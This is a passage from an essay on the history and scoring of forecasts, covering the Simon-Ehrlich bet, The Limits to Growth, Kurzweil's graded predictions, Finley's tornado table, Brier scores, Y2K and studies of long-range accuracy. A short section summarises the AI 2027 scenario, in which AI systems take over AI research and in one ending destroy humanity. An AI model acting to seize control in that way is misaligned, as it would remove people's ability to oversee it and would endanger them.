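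In 1980 Simon offered to bet on it, and let his opponents choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The terms were as follows:

1. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of September 1980, or $1,000 worth in all.
2. In September 1990 they would work out the price of the same quantities, after removing inflation.
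3. If the total had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference. If it had fallen, Ehrlich's side would pay.

Simon took the greater risk, since prices can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket was by then worth about $424, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

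Both men had agreed in advance on how the result would be judged, which makes this a much clearer test than most arguments about the future. But it covered only one decade, which began when metal prices were high after the inflation of the 1970s. A deep recession soon cut demand. The collapse in 1985 of an international agreement that had been holding up the price of tin also had little to do with either man's theory.

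In *The Bet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin reports that economists reran the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won 63 per cent of the time. This suggests that Simon was lucky in his decade, though the percentage is less reliable than it sounds. Neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so the data contain only about ten or eleven separate decades, and one long boom in metal prices can produce a run of wins for Ehrlich.

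The rerun also doesn't settle whether metal prices were the right thing to bet on. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new wager on fifteen trends, including global temperature and farmland per person. Simon refused, saying that these trends described physical conditions, while he was predicting that people's lives would improve. He could have been right about human welfare while Ehrlich was right about temperature. The 1980 wager is therefore evidence against the claim that population growth soon makes metals more expensive, but much weaker evidence about the environment.

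### What *The Limits to Growth* claimed

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) differed in form from Ehrlich's failed prophecy, although readers often remember it as a failed prophecy too. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, scientists and officials. Dennis Meadows had already described the project at the World Future Society's 1971 conference, so futurists heard of it before the general public did.

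The team built a computer model called World3, which tracked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. At each step from 1900 to 2100, the model used the current level of each quantity to calculate how fast the others would grow or shrink. More factories, for instance, meant more goods but also more pollution and faster use of minerals.

In the "standard run", the team assumed that the world economy would keep working much as it had in the past. Industry grows until the best mineral deposits run low, and then has to spend more and more of its capital on obtaining materials. Too little is left to replace worn-out factories, so industrial output falls. Farming, which depends on industry for fertiliser and machinery, also declines, and some decades into the twenty-first century the population starts to shrink. When the team doubled the supply of resources, growth lasted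 longer, but pollution then caused a collapse. In another run, they assumed that people would stabilise the population and industrial capital early and adopt cleaner technology, and there was no collapse before 2100.

The researchers therefore made conditional claims. In a passage that Rejeski and Olson quote, they wrote that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years "if the present growth trends" continued unchanged. They described their graphs as "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only". The standard run was a warning about where one set of assumptions led, and the stable run described an outcome they hoped governments would choose.

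Many critics have quoted the book's table of minerals as a list of dates on which each would run out. The calculation behind it is simple. If known reserves would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows by a proportion *r* each year, they last

T = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r* years.

The Limits to Growth calculated that known oil reserves would last 31 years at the rate of use around 1970, or 20 years if use grew by 3.9 per cent a year. With five times as much oil and the same growth, it gave 50 years, to show that growth uses up even a very large new supply surprisingly fast. A hostile reader can cite the 20-year figure alone as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992. The weakness is the starting figure, because known reserves are only what companies have so far found worth proving, and they keep looking for more.

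Researchers at the University of Sussex raised a deeper objection in 1973. In World3, population and industry could grow exponentially, while technology mostly improved in one-off steps. When the Sussex group let the supply of resources and the control of pollution improve by a small percentage every year as well, the collapse was postponed. How seriously to take the warning therefore depends largely on whether such improvement can continue for as long as growth does. Running the model could not settle this, because the modellers had to choose the rate of improvement themselves.

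### Fifty years of comparisons with data

Although the runs were conditional, later researchers have compared their numbers with real-world data. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that data from 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run more closely than the runs with comprehensive technology or a stable world.

Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), using newer data and a later version of the model. She compared four runs against measures of population, food, industrial output, pollution and other quantities. The runs with doubled resources and with rapid technical progress fitted best, and the stable-world run fitted worst. Growth slows or stops in both of the best-fitting runs, but only the one with doubled resources ends in a steep collapse. Herrington could not distinguish between these two runs with her data.

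In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted the model's settings to match the data up to 2022 as closely as possible. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later, but the model still produced growth followed by collapse, with the turn coming within about a decade.

These results are good evidence that the 1972 team described the growth phase sensibly, which Ehrlich did not do for the 1970s, but they are weak evidence for the collapse. The main runs lie close together until about 2020, so data from before then could hardly distinguish between them. Nebel's group also used the data to calibrate the model, so the resulting fit is not independent confirmation.

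### Hope and dread in the same hall

Witnesses disagree about whether the record crowd at Toronto was gloomy, as it should have been if alarm alone had drawn it. The opening session set Lester Brown, Aurelio Peccei of the Club of Rome and the economist Hazel Henderson, who all stressed natural limits, against optimists led by Herman Kahn. Myers, a consultant on conservation, thought opinion at the conference favoured those who stressed limits. The Christian Science Monitor described the mood as "upbeat, affirmative, can-do", and contrasted it with the despair of seven or eight years earlier, when, it said, only a few dozen futurists would have come. The newspaper exaggerated the contrast, since more than a thousand had come in 1971.

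The programme was very large, and both reporters probably heard what they were listening for. Still, their disagreement is a reason to doubt that the public simply moved from optimism to fear around 1970. People who dreaded the future and people who looked forward to it both bought tickets, partly to hear the two sides argue.

### Why the audience shrank

The Society's finances had been fragile even while it grew. Advertisers had little interest in *The Futurist*, because futurists as a group do not buy much of any particular product. Foundations mostly refused to help. Cornish therefore raised the dues repeatedly, which he says kept out young people and people in poor countries.

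The Society's members were growing older. Slaughter, who attended about a dozen of the conferences, complains that the same speakers presented much the same ideas, and cites a 31-year-old visitor who commented on the participants' age in 2000. The Society also faced more competition. Jim Dator, a veteran teacher of futures studies, recalls that *The Futurist* was once the only magazine about the future that most Americans were likely to come across. By the 2000s, any newspaper's technology pages and many websites offered something similar for little or nothing.

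As 2000 approached, the future event most people had heard of was the expected failure of the world's computers when their calendars changed. Rejeski and Olson write that the world "held its breath, and nothing happened". This was partly because programmers had spent years repairing the fault, but the public remembered a false alarm and was no more willing to listen to warnings.

The Society eventually suspended its magazine to save money. According to AAI Foresight, members at the 2016 meeting objected that they now had nothing to hand to possible recruits. Technical.ly's *World Future Society is bringing back its flagship magazine, 'The Futurist'* described plans to relaunch it after a year's gap.

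### When uncertainty did not raise demand

Public alarm did not bring the Society a large audience in 1974, which is some evidence against the popular explanation that futurists succeed because people consult them when they feel uncertain. The Arab oil embargo had left American drivers queuing for hours and sometimes fighting at petrol stations, and Cornish and his treasurer thought a public forum on energy would be useful and profitable. They recruited about fifty experts and secured Vice President Gerald Ford, who was widely expected to become president within months. Registrations were far lower than they had hoped. About 550 people took part, and the Society could not pay the hotel's bill when it arrived.

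One badly timed event proves little, and the Society's membership rose by 3,000 in 1973, the year the crisis began. The years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a stronger counterexample. Americans faced terrorism and two wars, and were increasingly concerned about the climate. Large companies turned to scenario planning, but the general public did not go back to futurists, and the Society's audience continued to shrink. In 2006 Rejeski and Olson judged that the country was paying less attention to the long run than it had in the 1970s.

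Cornish offers the plausible explanation that people want to solve their immediate problems before they think about later ones. Drivers in petrol queues were concerned with getting petrol. After the attacks, people wanted to know whether there would be another one, and they asked security experts. The readers of 1970 were uneasy, but most had secure jobs and the leisure to wonder about the year 2000. Uncertainty seems to have helped futurists when it was about the direction of society and left people time to read, but much less when it was about immediate problems.

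### The audience for forecasts about AI

Artificial intelligence has given forecasters a large public again, and the early stages resemble those of 1970. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. It was still about half in 2025. Concern jumped when the technology became visible, much as Toffler's readers responded to changes they could see in their own homes.

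The best-known forecast of this period came from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 he and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research. In one of its two endings, the companies race ahead and the machines wipe out humanity. In the other, people slow down and keep control. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it.

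Such polls measure worry, and worried people may never read a forecast. Pew's figures were also flat in the two years before *AI 2027* appeared, so *AI 2027* reached an audience that was already concerned rather than creating one. In other respects the pattern fits the 1970s, with a visible technology, a possible catastrophe and a quarrel between optimists and pessimists that draws in people from both sides.

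As with *The Limits to Growth*, readers were confused about what the forecasters meant. Kokotajlo's best guess at the time of publication was 2028, and his group presented the story as one plausible path, but many readers took the year in the title as the prediction. Toffler had avoided that risk by giving hardly any dates.

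## How an old prediction is scored

Readers of *AI 2027* could not agree on which year it predicted, and people who score old forecasts run into the same problem. They have to decide which statements were predictions, what date each applied to, what would make it true and who should judge. They also need to know how well someone with no special insight would have done.

Scores for the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, show how much these decisions matter. In 2010 he judged 86 per cent of his predictions in one of his books correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers mark predictions from the same book, and they judged fewer than half correct. The computer engineer Dan Luu marked a different list in 2022 and judged 7 per cent correct.

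Kurzweil built early machines that read print aloud and recognised speech. He argues that information technology improves exponentially, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Few futurists have given so many dates, which is a large part of why many people have graded his predictions.

### Turning a book into a list

A scorer needs all of a forecaster's predictions, because people who work from memory recall the great successes and the embarrassing mistakes. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) complained, with some justification, that a critic had listed three of his hits and five supposed misses and ignored the rest.

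Even people who have read the whole book can count its predictions differently. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009 and later divided them into 172 statements. In January 2010, Kurzweil himself counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them, or 94 per cent, correct or nearly so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. When he graded the same book again that October, he counted 147 and judged 127, or 86 per cent, correct or nearly so.

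Splitting a prediction into separate statements can inflate the forecaster's score. Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" that would help to drive cars on long journeys, and added that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so the forecast got half marks even though its only interesting part had failed. Splitting can also lower the score unfairly, since four statements that depend on one invention all fail if nobody invents it. Either way, 172 statements are much weaker evidence than 172 independent forecasts would be.

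### Dates and wording

Kurzweil gave himself some leeway on dates. He said he had predicted by decade, so he marked 12 predictions "essentially correct" that he expected to come true within a few years. One critic had attacked him over a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion calculations a second, which he had predicted for 2009 but IBM was planning to start up in 2012.

He applies the same reasoning to a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. If one first passed in 2033, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future would have been the better one. That is fair if the question is whether such a machine is possible. But Kurzweil took up forecasting because inventors fail when they get the timing wrong, and an inventor who launches a product four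 years early may well go bankrupt.

But lateness explains little of the disagreement over his score. He would still score 78 per cent without those 12 predictions, and Armstrong had his volunteers allow a two-year grace period, to the end of 2011.

A prediction's score can depend on how the scorer reads its wording. In his twelfth prediction for 2009, Kurzweil wrote that "cables are disappearing" and that communication between components such as mice, microphones, displays and printers "uses short-distance wireless technology". He marked it correct, pointing out that he had not said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, whose own office was full of cables, called it weakly true. Luu marked it false because even in 2022 cables had not come close to disappearing.

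Kurzweil and Luu largely agree about the facts. Kurzweil read the prediction as a claim about a trend, and wireless connections were spreading, while Luu read it as a claim about what a normal desk would look like. The prediction's first sentence supports Kurzweil's reading, but its second describes how the equipment works in 2009, when most displays and printers still had cables. "Weakly true" or "weakly false" would be a fair mark, and "correct" is too generous.

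Armstrong tried to limit such arguments with written rules, which he published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. Volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood a prediction to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Each volunteer still had to decide what words like "most" and "routinely" meant.

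### Who does the marking

Forecasters who score their own predictions know what they meant, but they also want to have been right. Kurzweil rates his own record highly, and so does another futurist, who in the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* judged 66 per cent of his own forecasts from the 1990s correct and a further 22 per cent "essentially correct".

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They marked 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia and given nearly the same instructions, the corresponding figures were 30 and 57 per cent. The share marked true or weakly true was thus 12 points lower with different volunteers, although the second group also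 chose which statements to mark.

Graders can also get the facts wrong. Kurzweil wrote that most chips of certain kinds already stacked their circuits in layers, so "three-dimensional chips" were in common use. IEEE Spectrum replied with a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would have about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. A volunteer who hadn't seen that survey could easily have accepted Kurzweil's claim.

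The graders could see that the predictions were Kurzweil's, so their admiration or scepticism could affect their marks. One reader suggested giving half the graders each statement as written and the other half its opposite. If the two groups' shares of "true" verdicts added up to more than 100 per cent, the graders were being lenient.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. About 12 per cent of the assessments were "true", 12 per cent "weakly true", 10 per cent "cannot decide", 15 per cent "weakly false" and 50 per cent "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false and most of which were about convincing virtual reality. The statement they rated truest was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

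Luu objected to adding up the marks because volunteers could skip statements, though 24 of the 34 marked every one. He instead averaged the marks for each statement, and only three of the 105 averages, or 3 per cent, round to "true". Luu does not mention that averaging pushes disputed statements towards the middle, since an average rounds to "true" only when nearly everyone agrees. Averaging also lowers the share of failures, with 32 statements, or 30 per cent, rounding to "false", compared with half of the individual marks. His 3 per cent is therefore better described as the share of predictions that nearly all the volunteers judged true.

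### Different lists or stricter graders?

| Grader | What they graded | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Correct or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | Nearly all the same statements | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
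| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions for 1985 to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

Luu scored predictions from a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. Luu counted four of 59 as true, or seven of 62 if he included some doubtful cases. But Kurzweil had calculated his figure from his predictions for 2009, whereas roughly three in five of those Luu scored were for 2019. Luu's result is therefore a good rebuttal of Diamandis's evidence but a less direct test of Kurzweil's figure.

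The table allows a rough estimate of how much the change of list matters. Suppose that Armstrong's volunteers had marked Luu's list, and had been as generous as they were with their own lists for the two dates. They would have given it about

0.4 × 42 + 0.6 × 24 ≈ 31 per cent.

Kurzweil's score falls 79 points, from 86 per cent by his own grading to 7 per cent by Luu's. The first 44 points, from 86 to 42, come from having different people mark the same chapter. The change of list accounts for about 11 more, from 42 to 31, and Luu's stricter marking for the last 24. If the calculation starts from the Youtopia volunteers' 30 per cent instead, the list accounts for only about four points. The estimate treats Wikipedia's summaries as comparable to Armstrong's statements, and it counts differences in how predictions were split and in the markers' factual knowledge as strictness. Even so, the choice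 of list probably explains no more than about a seventh of the gap.

Much of Luu's extra strictness comes from counting near misses as misses. If only "true" had counted in 2020, the volunteers' figure would have been 12 per cent instead of 24, much closer to his. A client could reasonably want either number, since a nearly correct forecast may be enough for a novelist but ruinous for an investor. But Kurzweil was wrong more often than he was right in every grading in the table except his own. The most favourable outside grading was Armstrong's own first check of ten randomly chosen predictions, which found five at least partly true and four at least partly false.

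### Finley's tornadoes

A hit rate is hard to interpret without a base rate, the frequency with which such events happen anyway. American meteorologists learned this in 1884 from John Finley of the Army Signal Corps, who, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, had been studying tornadoes since 1878. From March to May 1884 he stated twice a day, for each of 18 districts, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

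| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2 per cent by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

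But a person who always said "no tornado" would have missed all 51 cases, while Finley predicted 28 of them. Tornadoes followed 28 per cent of his warnings and less than 1 per cent of his all-clears, compared with 1.8 per cent of all his forecasts. He clearly had some skill, and the percentage of correct forecasts was a bad way to measure it.

Gilbert proposed a better measure. By luck alone, somebody who issued 100 warnings at random would have expected 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8, successes. Gilbert subtracted those from Finley's 28 successes, and also from the 123 cases in which Finley had forecast a tornado or one had occurred:

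(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) ≈ 0.22.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined that Finley's table combined the predictions of an infallible forecaster with those of a random guesser, and calculated that the infallible one would have had to make 52 per cent of them. Another critic, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, calculated a score of 0.14. All three scores are zero for a forecaster with no skill and one for a perfect forecaster, but they differ in how they penalise false alarms and misses. A formula can't be used to decide which mistake is worse, because that depends on the cost of a warning and the damage a tornado does.

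People still misread such scores. Finley's "odds ratio" of 45 compares the odds of a tornado after a warning with the odds after an all-clear. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page, explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, but 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

Finley's table also depends on earlier decisions about wording and evidence. He had forecast conditions "favorable for tornadoes", a weaker claim than forecasting a tornado, but he scored the two as the same. He also admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported.

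### Allowing for difficulty

Finley's critics could count the days without tornadoes, but there is no similar count for wireless printers or virtual tutors, because each happens once or not at all. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent accuracy was far above chance, since a detailed prediction can fail in many ways. It is far above what random guessing would achieve, but any informed person in 1999 would also have done better than random guessing.

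Easy predictions can raise a score without showing any skill. Armstrong told his graders not to mark down obvious predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have counted in full. This protects forecasters from graders who find everything obvious in hindsight, but it also lets a cautious forecaster outscore a bold one by making safe predictions. Luu found that most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were easy ones, including that there would be no global economic collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019. Use of the implants had been growing steadily since before he wrote. Kurzweil's admirers excuse his misses because he makes bold predictions, but that defence works only if some of the bold ones came true.

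A better comparison would use other people's views from the time. One of Armstrong's readers remembered reading Kurzweil's book at school when it came out and noting in the margin which predictions he agreed with. Notes like these from a few hundred readers would show which predictions were surprising in 1999, and whether Kurzweil was right about those more often than his readers were. A scorer can approximate this today with old newspapers and industry forecasts. IEEE Spectrum checked Kurzweil's celebrated prediction of an online society this way and found that the French were already using almost three million terminals for everyday tasks in 1987, three years before he published it.

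### The Brier score

Kurzweil mostly wrote flat statements, so nobody can tell which of them he was sure about. A forecaster who gives probabilities can be scored more precisely. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The overall score is the average across all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and one is the score of somebody who is always certain and always wrong.

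If a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster whose 70 per cent forecasts come true 70 per cent of the time averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on them, which is only slightly better. One failed 70 per cent forecast is no sign of incompetence, since three in ten of them should fail.

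The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the real chance of an event is q, the expected score works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Finley's forecasts would have scored better with probabilities. Treated as 100 per cent or zero, they score 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for always saying "no tornado". Had he given a 28 per cent chance of a tornado with each warning and 0.85 per cent with each all-clear, he would have scored 0.0153. Always giving the base rate of 1.8 per cent scores 0.0179, so he would have beaten it by 14 per cent, the same as Doolittle's figure. He could not have known those exact percentages in advance, but even rough ones would have shown that he had some skill.

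Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some events are much harder to predict than others. Forecasting tournaments deal with this by giving everyone the same questions.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Everything so far assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. That was true of Finley's tornado forecasts, but a prediction about people may change what they do.

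A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton, who made the idea famous in 1948, used the example of a financially sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it cannot pay them all at once. The rumour comes true, but that is not evidence that the people who started it understood banking.

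Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, held for so long partly because engineers worked hard to meet it. Luu recalls that the semiconductor industry published a roadmap based on the forecast and that companies raced to beat the roadmap. Engineers still had to solve the technical problems, but the forecast gave them a common target.

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicted. If a forecaster says that a dam will burst and engineers repair it, an ordinary scorer counts the forecast as a miss, even though it may have been very useful. Forecasters can avoid this by stating the condition, as in "unless somebody repairs the dam, it will probably burst by spring". The scorer then has to work out what would have happened without the repairs.

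That also gives forecasters an excuse, because almost anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can claim to have prevented it. The claim is credible only if people acted on the warning in time and did enough to make the difference. The best evidence comes from similar places where nobody acted.

### Was Y2K a successful warning?

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the most expensive test of such a claim. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts or delivery dates. Warnings ranged from wrong bills to failed power grids and banks. Americans alone spent about $100 billion on preparations, and computers caused little disruption anywhere when 2000 arrived.

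The fault was real, and some systems failed before anyone repaired them. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of his cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers who tested old banking and payroll software also found many date errors, which would have caused far more failures if left unrepaired.

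None of this shows that society would have broken down without the repairs. The most useful evidence on that question comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and many small American businesses made no preparations at all. They did not have conspicuously more trouble than everyone else, though they should have suffered badly if the most alarming forecasts about unrepaired computers had been right.

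The comparison is not quite fair, however. Russia depended less on computers, and its engineers were used to running equipment by hand. Italian companies could install software that American suppliers had already corrected. The small American firms that skipped repairs still relied on banks, telephones and electricity that others had repaired, so their experience is better evidence of what happens when a few people skip the work than when everyone does. A shop with one computer could also sensibly wait for something to break and then fix it, but that would have been reckless for a bank with thousands of connected programs.

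A better test would compare organisations with the same equipment and suppliers but different amounts of repair. Without such a test, the most reasonable conclusion is that the repairs prevented a great many failures, some serious, in large, old systems such as those at banks and government departments. The forecasts of general collapse were exaggerated, and a good deal of the money was probably spent checking equipment that would have worked anyway or that its owners could have fixed cheaply in January.

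Individual forecasters should be scored separately. A programmer who warned in 1993 that banks must rewrite their software was making a conditional forecast, and the evidence mostly supports it. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70 per cent when the repairs were well under way, so he could have allowed for them. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, which gives him a Brier score of 0.49 on that question.

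## What the scores of long-range predictions show

The Kurzweil gradings cover only one forecaster. Several researchers have graded old forecasts by many people and organisations to find out how well people in general can forecast ten or more years ahead. The share they judged correct ranges from 14 per cent in one study to 76 per cent in another. Much of that gap comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as correct.

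### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For an assessment published in 2002, Richard Albright had eight people from industry and universities separately rate each prediction on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant one that still might. The other two ratings were for predictions that were wrong or baffling. Albright counted a prediction as right if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

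The judges gave their best marks to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, broadcasting from satellites to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (listed twice), missile defence, and digging and mining with nuclear explosives. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises Albright's results by field. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in all other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computing and communications equipment had already been improving and getting cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

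Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's marks and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their first list. They described a second list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. Each item on the first list should therefore have had a better than 83 per cent chance, but fewer than half came true.

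A forecaster who gives everything a 90 per cent chance and is right 45 per cent of the time has a Brier score of

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Muehlhauser also considers a kinder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant a probability of perhaps 65 per cent. That would still score 0.29.

Kahn and Wiener had also written that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser seems right to apply this only to their broad scenarios, since they introduced the list as innovations that would probably happen. It is harder to decide whether 45 per cent is a good result, because nobody asked other engineers in 1967 which of the hundred innovations they expected.

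### Forecasts that had to come true on time

Albright's judges only had to decide whether something existed by 2000, so an invention that arrived in 1975 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999. Fye and colleagues (2013) set a stricter test in a study that grew out of work for the Pentagon's research office. They checked some 300 technology forecasts and counted one as correct only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, while one forecast in 1970 for 2000 had to happen between 1991 and 2009. By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, which Fye and colleagues thought was worse than random guessing.

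Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid the same firm to find out whether this also held outside technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, the Global 2000 Report, United Nations projections and two NASA studies. Her team could establish what had happened for 435 of the forecasts, of which 152 (35 per cent) were right by the 30 per cent rule.

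The team left more than 300 forecasts unchecked for lack of time or evidence. These may have been less accurate than average, since events that happened usually leave more records than events that didn't.

The two studies are hardest to reconcile on long-range technology forecasts, where Fye's group found 14 per cent right and Mullins found 37 per cent. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. The two NASA studies supplied 65 of Mullins's forecasts, of which 34 were right. If all 65 counted as technology, 13 of her other 63 technology forecasts were right, or 21 per cent. NASA also had an advantage over most forecasters because it decided which spacecraft to build.

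Mullins compared her results with random guesses of between 1 and 36 years ahead, for an event that could happen at any time in a 59-year span. The average guess is about 18 years ahead and counts as correct if the event falls within a window of roughly 12 years, about a fifth of the span. She put the success rate of such guesses at 21 per cent.

Forecasters who used computer models, scenarios or measured trends beat the guesser. Mullins concludes that experts giving their opinions did too, but her test does not support that. The experts were right 17 per cent of the time, and the test showed only that this was not clearly worse than 21 per cent.

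The random guesser is a doubtful standard because it is tested only on events that are sure to happen sometime in 59 years, while real forecasters also predict things that never happen. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the random-guess models in both studies unconvincing. He would prefer to compare forecasts with a simple extrapolation from earlier figures, but such comparisons are often unavailable.

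### How the Delphi forecasts turned out

Mullins graded 61 forecasts from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi study and found 11 right, or 18 per cent. That was the lowest share for any document from which she checked more than one forecast.

Her team had to interpret many of the forecasts before grading them. The panel expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks how accurate they must be to count as reliable. The panel also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. A few items seemed to exist already. For example, the panel expected a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

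Most of the failed forecasts were wrong about whether something would happen, not just about when. Mullins kept 58 expert forecasts for her statistics, nearly all of them from the Delphi study. Ten came true within the allowed window, nine came true outside it, and 39 had not come true when she checked. The 19 events that did occur happened about six years earlier, on average, than the experts had predicted.

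Mullins found that forecasters who extended measured trends were right 48 per cent of the time, three times as often as experts. This is weaker evidence against the Delphi method than it looks, because the experts in the science panel were predicting breakthroughs that the world urgently needed, while half of the trend forecasts were UN projections of urban and rural populations. A fair comparison would put the same questions to a Delphi panel and to forecasters who extend measured trends.

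A much smaller Delphi study did better. Kott and Perconti describe a check of 18 predictions about American mental health care that forecasters made in 1981. The forecasters expected nine developments to happen within thirty years and nine not to. In 2011 researchers judged 13 of the 18 predictions correct, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

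Japan's government has used the method in national surveys that ask experts about future science and technology, held about every five years since 1971. About twenty years after the first survey, officials judged that a little over a quarter of its topics had come true in full, and about two-thirds at least in part. Whether the survey looks like a success or a failure therefore depends on how a reader counts the partial cases. Ministries and companies also used the surveys to choose what to research, so the forecasts may have helped bring about some of the technologies.

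### Why the military forecasts look so accurate

Kott and Perconti, both senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the 76 per cent figure. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s. The sources ranged from a formal think-tank report to *The War in 2020*, an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields, using only public information. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the score, giving extra weight to whoever knew the subject best.

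A forecast counted as right if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically advanced country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use, even if no army had adopted it. The scientists could give part marks to a forecast that was half or mostly true. The 76 per cent is the average of the final marks.

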